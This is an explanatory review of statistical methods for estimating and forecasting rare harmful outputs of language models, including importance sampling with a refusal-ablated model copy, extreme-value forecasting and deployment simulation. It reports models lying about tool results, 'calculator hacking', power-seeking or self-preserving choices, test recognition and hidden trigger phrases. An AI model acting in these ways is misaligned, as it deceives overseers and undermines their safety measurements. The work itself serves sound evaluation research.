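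A single random sample can still be unrepresentative. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes random sampling as often strong but unstable. Ndzomga's data include CoreBench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Rankings based on random samples of about 14 of its tasks had correlations with the full ranking that ranged from 0.59 to 0.91. The developer therefore needs a sample large enough to detect the side effect in question, as calculated in the first section.

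Another safeguard is to check whether the model's answers fit the formula. A tester could add 20 easy questions, each of which the formula gives the model a 95% chance of answering correctly. The expected number of failures is one, and five or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 tests. That result would mean that the predictions are unreliable for this model and that the developer should run the full suite. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses disagreement between prediction methods as a related warning sign to help estimate when a predicted score is unreliable.

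Neither safeguard reliably catches new failures on a small but important group of questions. If a measure causes failures on 50 questions out of 10,000, a random sample of 200 has more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all. A developer should therefore always run every question on which a new failure would be unacceptable, such as requests for help with weapons or questions about dangerous drug doses, even if the formula assigns it little information.

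These safeguards use up much of the saving. For a suite of 50,000 questions, an adaptive test would use 500. Adding 3,900 random questions, enough to detect a one-point drop if 5% of answers change, and 3,000 critical questions brings the total to 7,400. The test is then about seven times shorter than the full suite, rather than 100 times shorter.

Almost all of those questions come from the random sample and the critical set, so adaptive testing is most useful earlier, when the developer is still choosing between settings. Screening ten settings with 500 questions each takes 5,000 answers instead of 500,000. The developer can then give the other 6,900 questions only to the chosen setting and the original model.

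## Estimating rare harmful outputs from fewer samples

Even with a shorter test suite, a tester may need many answers to the same question. A chatbot normally picks each token at random according to probabilities the model calculates, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time. When failures are rare, importance sampling can require far fewer answers than plain Monte Carlo sampling. The tester samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results to estimate the true rate.

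### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

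| Model | Harmful on a single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests when it answered each one once, and on about 232 when it answered each 10,000 times. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each model had given about 1,000 answers per request.

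Some of these failures could be false alarms, because even a very accurate judge will make mistakes across 10,000 tries. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 7,400 would produce the 74% through false alarms alone. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally common for every model, they explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points.

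This test takes 3.13 million answers per model, or about $31,000 at one cent each.

### How the reweighting works

To save most of those answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model. They use activation steering to partly remove the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. For each request, the tester then takes these steps:

1. Have the copy answer the request, say, 500 times.
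2. Have the judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. Calculate the probability of each exact answer under the original model and under the copy, and divide the first by the second to get the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of answers.

With p(x) as the original's probability of giving answer x, q(x) as the copy's, and h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one,

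estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the true failure rate, as long as the copy can give every harmful answer that the original can. The third step takes little computation because the answer already exists and only has to be run through each model once.

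### What equal and unequal weights do to the saving

Suppose that the original fails once in 10,000 answers and the copy once in ten. If steering makes every harmful answer more common by the same factor, each has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 answers from the copy, the tester expects 50 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The only uncertainty is in the number of harmful answers. With r as the copy's failure rate,

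relative error = √[(1 − r) / (r × n)] = √(0.9 / 50) ≈ 13%

Plain sampling would need about 556,000 answers to get an error this small. At one cent per answer, that would cost $5,560 instead of $5.

Real savings are far smaller, because steering makes some harmful answers much more common and others hardly more common at all. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that includes this effect:

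relative error² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how much the mix of harmful answers differs between the two models. It is zero if the copy produces the different kinds of harmful answer in the same proportions as the original. If D is 49, 50 harmful answers carry about as much information as one answer would with equal weights.

Suppose that half of the original's harmful answers are plain instructions and the other half are instructions hidden in a story. Steering increases the frequency of plain instructions to almost one in ten answers, but only doubles that of stories, to one in 10,000. Each plain-instruction answer then has a weight of about 0.0005, and each story has a weight of 0.5.

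About 95 of every 100 tests with 500 answers contain no story. In these tests, the tester estimates a failure rate of about one in 20,000, half the true rate, and infers from the equal weights that the error is only 13%. In most of the other five tests, a single story raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

| Harmful answers from the copy | D | Relative error with 500 answers | Plain answers needed to match it | Saving |
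|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the original | 0 | 13% | 556,000 | 1,100 times |
| Different mix | 49 | 100% | 10,000 | 20 times |
| Stories almost missing | 249 | 224% | 2,000 | 4 times |

### Keeping the weights under control

Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original's probability is 2% higher than the copy's at each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is about 52.

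Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. The first is mixing, which draws each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities. If half of the blend comes from the original, no token's ratio can exceed 2. The second is switching, in which the copy writes only the opening tokens and the original finishes the answer, so every later token has a ratio of 1. With an even blend and a switch after ten tokens, no answer can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Switching suits cases where the harm depends on how an answer begins, such as whether the model refuses. It would probably help less with harm that develops late in a long answer.

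The tester still has to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often but moves the copy further from the original, so the copy that produces the most harmful answers is rarely the best one. Angell and colleagues choose these settings with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers under random settings, weight the harmful ones, and pick the settings under which those weighted answers would have been most probable. They can try another combination with a pass over the existing answers, without generating new ones.

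They ran this search on 10% of the requests and used the best settings it found for all the requests. The chosen copy had a smaller error than copies steered at the other strengths they tried. However, settings that work well on average could work badly for some requests.

### The saving in practice

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 answers by the copy with estimates from 10,000 answers by the original and found them close for most requests. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At one cent per answer, a test with 1,000 answers per request would cost about $3,100 per model, plus the cost of searching for settings, instead of $31,000.

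They also tried the method on harmless but leading questions, 20 to provoke flattery and 20 to provoke made-up facts. It did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was bigger for flattery, which was rarer.

Angell and colleagues chart the errors as an average ratio to the estimates from 10,000 answers. Those estimates are very uncertain for rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers produces one harmful answer on average in a sample of that size, and a single harmful answer is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers were harmful, which would happen 37% of the time at a failure rate of one in 10,000.

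The evidence is therefore fairly good for rates of one in 1,000 and above, but it can't confirm the method's smallest estimates, which go down to one in 200 billion. At low rates, the method could reduce the number of answers needed by more than a factor of 20, but the comparison is too noisy to show this. If the factor is 20, 500 answers give an error of about 100% at a rate of one in 10,000, as in the table's second row. An estimate with that much error can distinguish this rate from one in 100, but not from one in 20,000.

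*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports errors from a rerun of the method, which averaged five runs of 1,024 answers each from Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. By the usual formula, even one run of plain sampling with 1,024 answers would typically have been off by 19%, 16% and 62%.

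This result is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. In the disinformation category, the rerun's copy gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original, so the copy wasn't really unsafe. Liu and colleagues also have a rival method to promote. The rerun does show that using a badly tuned copy can be worse than using none.

Their other experiment is more worrying because the estimates were poor even though the copy often produced harm. A tiny story-writing model produced toxic text in about one in 80,000 stories, and the copy did so in 45% of them. Yet the estimates had a standard deviation of three times the true rate, and about 11% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Importance sampling needed about 1.6 times as many samples here as plain sampling, by the formula Liu and colleagues use to rate their own method.

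An alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then duplicates answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts each answer's weight to compensate. On the story task, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. That saving is modest, but the method avoids the problem of an unsuitable copy of the model.

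### Harm that the copy seldom produces

In the example with the stories, a tester can't tell from the typical sample that half the harm is missing. Yang and colleagues make the same point about importance sampling in general. Similar weights among the harmful answers a tester has seen can't show that the copy covers the ones nobody has seen.

Liu and colleagues tested a related failure by widening the definition of harm after they had drawn the samples. Under the original definition, the steered copy's estimate was within 3% of the true rate. They then lowered the toxicity score at which an output counted as harmful, which raised the true rate from one in 23,000 to one in 3,500. The estimate from the old samples was 58% too low. A tester who knows the definition has changed can tune a new copy, but can't do this for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

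Angell and colleagues need examples of harm to both build and tune the copy, so the copy will tend to produce harm that resembles those examples. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the copy instead of steering it. They reward the copy for moving towards the event and penalise it for straying too far from the original, which works even before they have found any examples of the event. They tested this method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true rates they could establish separately.

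For one group of events with rates below one in ten million, such as the appearance of a particular word, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true rate. But if the training signal favours only some of the ways an event can happen, the copy may miss the others.

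One check that takes little effort is to collect harmful answers from elsewhere, such as red-teaming or user reports, and calculate their weights. In the example, a single story would be enough to show the gap, because its weight is 1,000 times that of a plain instruction.

Comparing estimates from before and after a safety measure can also mislead a developer. If the measure makes the model harder to steer, the steered copy will refuse more often, and the estimated failure rate could fall even though the model's actual rate has not changed. Reporting the steered copy's own failure rate next to each estimate would reveal this.

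### Mistakes by the judge

False alarms can greatly inflate an estimate from a small weighted sample. In the worked case, the original refuses almost every time and the copy refuses 90% of the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 answers, the estimate rises by one in 450, which is 22 times the true failure rate. A person should therefore read the flagged answers, starting with those that have the largest weights. There are about 50 to read, which takes an afternoon.

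Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to notice, but the unsafe copy makes them easier to find. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, about ten of the copy's 460 unflagged answers are harmful, and a person who reads 100 of the 460 will probably find one or two. Only one in 50,000 of the original's unflagged answers would be harmful.

### Other ways of asking

An accurate estimate for one request may not hold when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant to trick the model, but they often changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 45% of the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread".

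Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed that it was real. In 100 tries per prompt on 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

For the xenophobia request, even if the other 24 paraphrases never produced harm, the average harm rate over all 25 would be 1.8%, or 90 times the rate for the original wording. A tester who used plain sampling to draw 500 answers to the original wording would have only about a 10% chance of seeing harm. Drawing 20 answers to each of the 25 paraphrases instead would almost certainly reveal it. It therefore makes sense to vary the wording first and save importance sampling for requests that still look safe afterwards.

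### Models that a tester can only query

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals to steer it, and to the probability of every token to compute the weights. Outside testers usually lack this access. Models that reason before answering are also harder to test this way, because the weight has to cover the reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their formula to such models but did not test it on them.

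Subset simulation, a method from engineering, needs only prompts and answers. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(extreme) = P(moderate) × P(severe, given moderate) × P(extreme, given severe)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it in a system called RARETRAP to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write far too much. The procedure has four steps:

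1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts until there are 1,000 again. If a changed prompt's answer falls below the threshold, discard the change and count the old prompt again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length.

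For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was 20,000 tokens, and the thresholds on the way were 878, 1,719 and 8,118. A tenth of the prompts passed each threshold, and 33.5% of the last set reached the target. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. The run took 3,700 queries, in which plain sampling would have found about one such prompt. If all the prompts were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need around 100,000 queries to match it. The actual error is larger, because each changed prompt resembles the one it came from.

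Eshra and colleagues report results from as few as 200 queries, but only for common events. RARETRAP stops after the first 200 prompts if at least 20 of them reach the target, so those estimates come from plain sampling. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open models. Rarer events took between 1,900 and 3,700 queries. In four cases Eshra and colleagues compared repeated runs with plain sampling and found close agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

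The estimates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a program picks by matching random numbers to the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the estimated rate of over-long answers was 55% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare models on the same set of prompts. A developer could also use them to compare a model before and after a safety measure.

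RARETRAP's tests covered only over-long and repetitive answers, which waste money but rarely hurt anyone. Both have a natural scale, so the search can move from long answers to longer ones. Many dangerous failures have no such scale. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, where no obvious score measures how close the agent came to doing so. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase, no milder misbehaviour will lead the search to that phrase, and the tester could run every stage correctly and still miss the failure.

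### Searching activations instead of text

Small changes to text can have large effects, which makes a gradual search difficult. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies a similar staged method to activations, which can change smoothly. It estimates how often a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The score at each stage is the gap between that token and the most likely other token.

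To do this, they fit a statistical distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and then search it for activations that produce the token. If the fitted distribution makes extreme activations too rare, the estimate will be too low, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates to this. The search can also find activations that no actual text would produce. The models had only one to four layers, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a modern chatbot. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as a guarantee of safety.

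Older methods that search through text often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. An older activation method tended to overestimate the rates. The new activation method's estimates were closer to the true rates on average but varied more. Which of the two activation methods did better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. An overestimate may lead to unnecessary work, but an estimate that is ten times too low could lead a developer to release a model that fails ten times as often as intended.

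An estimate of zero is especially easy to misread. By the rule of three, 500 plain samples without a failure put the failure rate below 0.6%. If the 500 samples come from an unsafe copy instead, that limit applies only to the copy, and the original could still fail more than 0.6% of the time.

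## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on one request, but a popular chatbot receives billions of different requests, and a developer can test only a small share of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a model comes to failing on each test request, then extrapolates from the requests where it comes closest.

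### From the worst test queries to the worst real ones

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model shows a particular behaviour, such as giving weapons instructions, when it answers that query once.

When these probabilities vary widely, the first failures come mostly from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Suppose that 99,999 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a billion and one more has 10%. That single query accounts for 99.9% of the expected failures. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries.

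They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, shows that the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, under which the share of values above s is

S(s) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(s − μ)/β))

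where μ sets the location and β the spread. For high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε when ε is tiny, so

ln S(s) ≈ −(s − μ)/β = a × s + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

This is a straight line. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so −ln n = a × s + b, and

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back to probabilities, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than one.

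Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the tenth highest is one in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. One query in 100 therefore reaches at least 10⁻⁵, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. Extending the line means multiplying by 0.6 again for each further tenfold increase.

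| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 63 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.65 | 1 in 4 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points, but the forecast still depends on very few queries. If the top query in the example had measured one in 300 instead of one in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in four.

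Measuring such small probabilities by plain sampling would take hundreds of thousands of answers per query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

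The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. Jones and colleagues based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared it with results for up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 in one experiment. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a model) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions.

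The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries affect its shape far more than the tail does. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
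| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The method beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights a better result: 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. Across all settings the share was 72%, so the other 28% must have missed by roughly three powers of ten or more on average to produce an average error of 1.7. The method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the less safe kind of error.

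A smaller experiment used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 or 500 per query. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that the highest value in the test would not rise gave an error of a factor of three. This is the most practical evidence for the method, but the experiment reached only 10,000 queries. At one cent per answer, 1,000 test queries with 100 answers each would cost $1,000.

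None of these experiments extrapolated by much more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received daily in 2025 would require extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million.

### Deciding where red-teaming effort goes

A red-teamer with a fixed budget can buy many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 1,000 attacks from each of two models, extrapolated the trend in each sample to the number of attacks the budget would buy, and chose the model with the higher forecast. In one case the expensive model's attacks were more dangerous, but the forecasts correctly led them to choose the cheap model, which could produce ten times as many.

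The forecast was right about which model was better in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when the choice matters most. A developer could compare topics in the same way and send human red-teamers to those where the forecast risk rises fastest, though nobody has shown that human attackers' success follows the same trend.

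### Query-level risk on unseen queries

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates that count any answer the judge considers harmful. They then use these query-level risks to predict the worst risk among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of test queries exceed τ, for example, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including one that does.

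They tried this on their 7,725 paraphrased requests, using 30% as the test and 70% as the deployment, and the predictions were close. The trial was fairly easy, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set and, with 25 paraphrases per request, a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both sets. If no test query exceeds τ, the formula estimates zero risk for any n, so a developer who wants to forecast something worse than the test contained still has to extrapolate the tail.

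At 500 answers per query, the 2,300 or so test queries would cost about $12,000.

### Bounds on the time to the first unsafe answer

A user who dislikes an answer can ask for another, so a developer may want to know how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If answers are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first 105 have a 90% chance of all being safe.

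Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict how many samples a prompt will take to produce a failure, then correct its predictions using separate calibration prompts. Sampling every calibration prompt until it fails would take too long, so they select some at random, sample each up to a limit, and give more weight to those that were less likely to be selected. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends before some patients have died.

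Let T be the position of the first unsafe answer to a new prompt X, and L(X) the lower bound. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data D used to build the bound,

P(T ≥ L(X) | D) ≥ 1 − α

The theorem gives a slightly weaker guarantee. With m calibration prompts and no weight above γ, the probability is at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / m]

With 20,000 calibration prompts, α at 10% and δ at 5%, this guarantees coverage of about 87% if γ is 1, but only 72% if γ is 10. In an experiment with 99,442 sentence openings and a small Llama model, actual coverage stayed close to the 90% target.

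The guarantee holds for any model and any predictor, however poor, even if each answer depends on earlier ones. It requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and it holds only on average across prompts. A 90% guarantee could still hold if a tenth of prompts concerned weapons and the model failed earlier than the bound on every one of them. A developer also can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and claim the 90% guarantee for that group.

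The method is not cheap to set up either. Training the predictor took 500 answers for each of about 50,000 prompts. At one cent each, those 25 million answers would cost $250,000, although a model this small costs far less to run. Once trained, the predictor gives a bound for a new prompt in a single run.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

All these forecasts require test queries that resemble real ones. OpenAI gets them from its own users, in a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

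1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a judge count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real traffic.

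OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
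|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts it has reasoned are false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, and it was forecast to fall when it in fact tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. When they compared simulations that differed only in whose conversations they used, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

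OpenAI's usual tests rerun prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied and a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests did so in seven. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall as the simulation and takes no extra work. The simulation beat this assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, though developers don't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

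OpenAI registered one set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after release but before the researchers had looked at the results. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline.

Outside testers can try the same method on public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Generating 100,000 replies at one cent each would cost $1,000. Judging them could cost more, because checking each reply separately for 20 behaviours would take two million readings.

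### Why rare events drop out

Deployment simulation is plain Monte Carlo sampling, so how rare a failure it can measure depends on the number of replies sampled. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times daily. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including that failure.

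New kinds of misbehaviour take more evidence to detect than known ones, because somebody has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and could rule out new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. Even that limit assumed that their automated search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that, in a retrospective check, the search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

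### Realistic contexts and models that recognise tests

Real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

The measured failure rate is still correct even if the model sometimes suspects a test, as long as it does so equally often, and in the same kinds of conversation, in simulation and in real use. Any effect on its behaviour is then the same in both. Similar average rates of suspicion don't prove that this condition holds, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

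Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, at first chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access.

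### Failures that a forecast can miss

A smooth tail of test scores gives no information about a failure that has a separate cause. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees a phrase that occurs in one query in 50,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores will form the same line as they would for a model without this flaw. The phrase would appear about 20 times in a million real queries. A simulation with 200,000 real conversations would probably include the phrase, but only if people were already using it.

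Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method of Jones and colleagues can forecast badly even when extrapolating a short distance. They used toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. They explain that forecasts can be too low because the test is missing a rare kind of input, or because the tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line.

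Users can also change their habits after release. Old conversations worked fairly well for forecasting across GPT-5 models because usage differed little between them, but these were all chatbots with similar abilities. If a new model can manage bank accounts, earlier conversations won't show what people will ask it to do with them. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so their forecasts provide little information about failures there.

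Attackers don't draw their queries at random. Jones and colleagues assume they do, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, its frequency depends on how many people copy it, which can't be predicted from any property of the model's tail.

A new safety measure can invalidate an old fit by changing the shape of the tail. In the earlier example, suppose the measure lowers the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A developer who reuses the old factor of 0.6 would forecast a highest value of one in 63 among 100,000 queries. But if the measure works better on ordinary requests than on unusual ones, the tenth highest value might have fallen to one in ten billion. The exponent would then be multiplied by 0.5 instead of 0.6 with each tenfold increase in queries, and the correct forecast would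 be one in 18. Retesting the 1,000 queries after every change would catch this, unless the test lacks the requests that the measure fails to cover.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that forecasts of its failures become accurate. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a median factor of 3.3. However, it also makes the forecast a training target, so a developer would need to check the forecast's accuracy on kinds of input that the training did not cover.

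### Checking the forecast after release

The most direct way to check a forecast is to repeat the measurement on real traffic, as Williams and colleagues did. This can expose a bad forecast quickly. For calculator hacking, the forecast implied 0.3 cases in 20,000 replies, but 20,000 real replies would have contained about seven. Judging them at one cent each would have cost $200, with no need to generate new ones.

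For an extreme-value forecast, the developer can compare the highest elicitation probabilities in real queries with the line. The highest of n values varies a lot by chance, so a sensible alarm level is the forecast for 20 × n queries. If the forecast is right, at least one of n queries should exceed that level only about 5% of the time. In the original example, the alarm level for the first 10,000 real queries is the forecast for 200,000, or about 12%. If the model fails more than about 12% of the time on any one of those queries, the developer should distrust the forecast for a million. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest value continuously and updating the forecast as queries arrive. A tester can reduce the number of answers needed by stopping sampling on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

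A gradual release makes these checks more useful, because the developer can find the error while few people are using the model. The checks will still miss triggers too rare to appear in the early traffic. The comparison also can't reveal failures that the judge misses, because the same judge produces both the forecast and the result. People have to find those by reading a sample of the replies the judge passed and following up user complaints.

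## Stopping a test early and judging with models instead of people

A tester can also save money by stopping a test as soon as the result is clear and by having a model judge the answers instead of a person. Both shortcuts work well for common failures but need much more care with rare ones.

### Estimates that settle too soon

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 risky prompts, up to 100 times each at one setting. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and Broadwater suggests testers could stop there. By Broadwater's figures, testing a model on 225 prompts with 50 answers to each would cost $0.95, including the judge, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each.

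The extra answers were worth the money. Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 with three answers per prompt, but failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time with 100.

Estimates settle quickly when failures are this common, but they can settle at zero when failures are rare. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 answers, 50 answers will contain no failure 95% of the time. The estimate then stays at zero from the first answer to the fiftieth and looks stable, although 50 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

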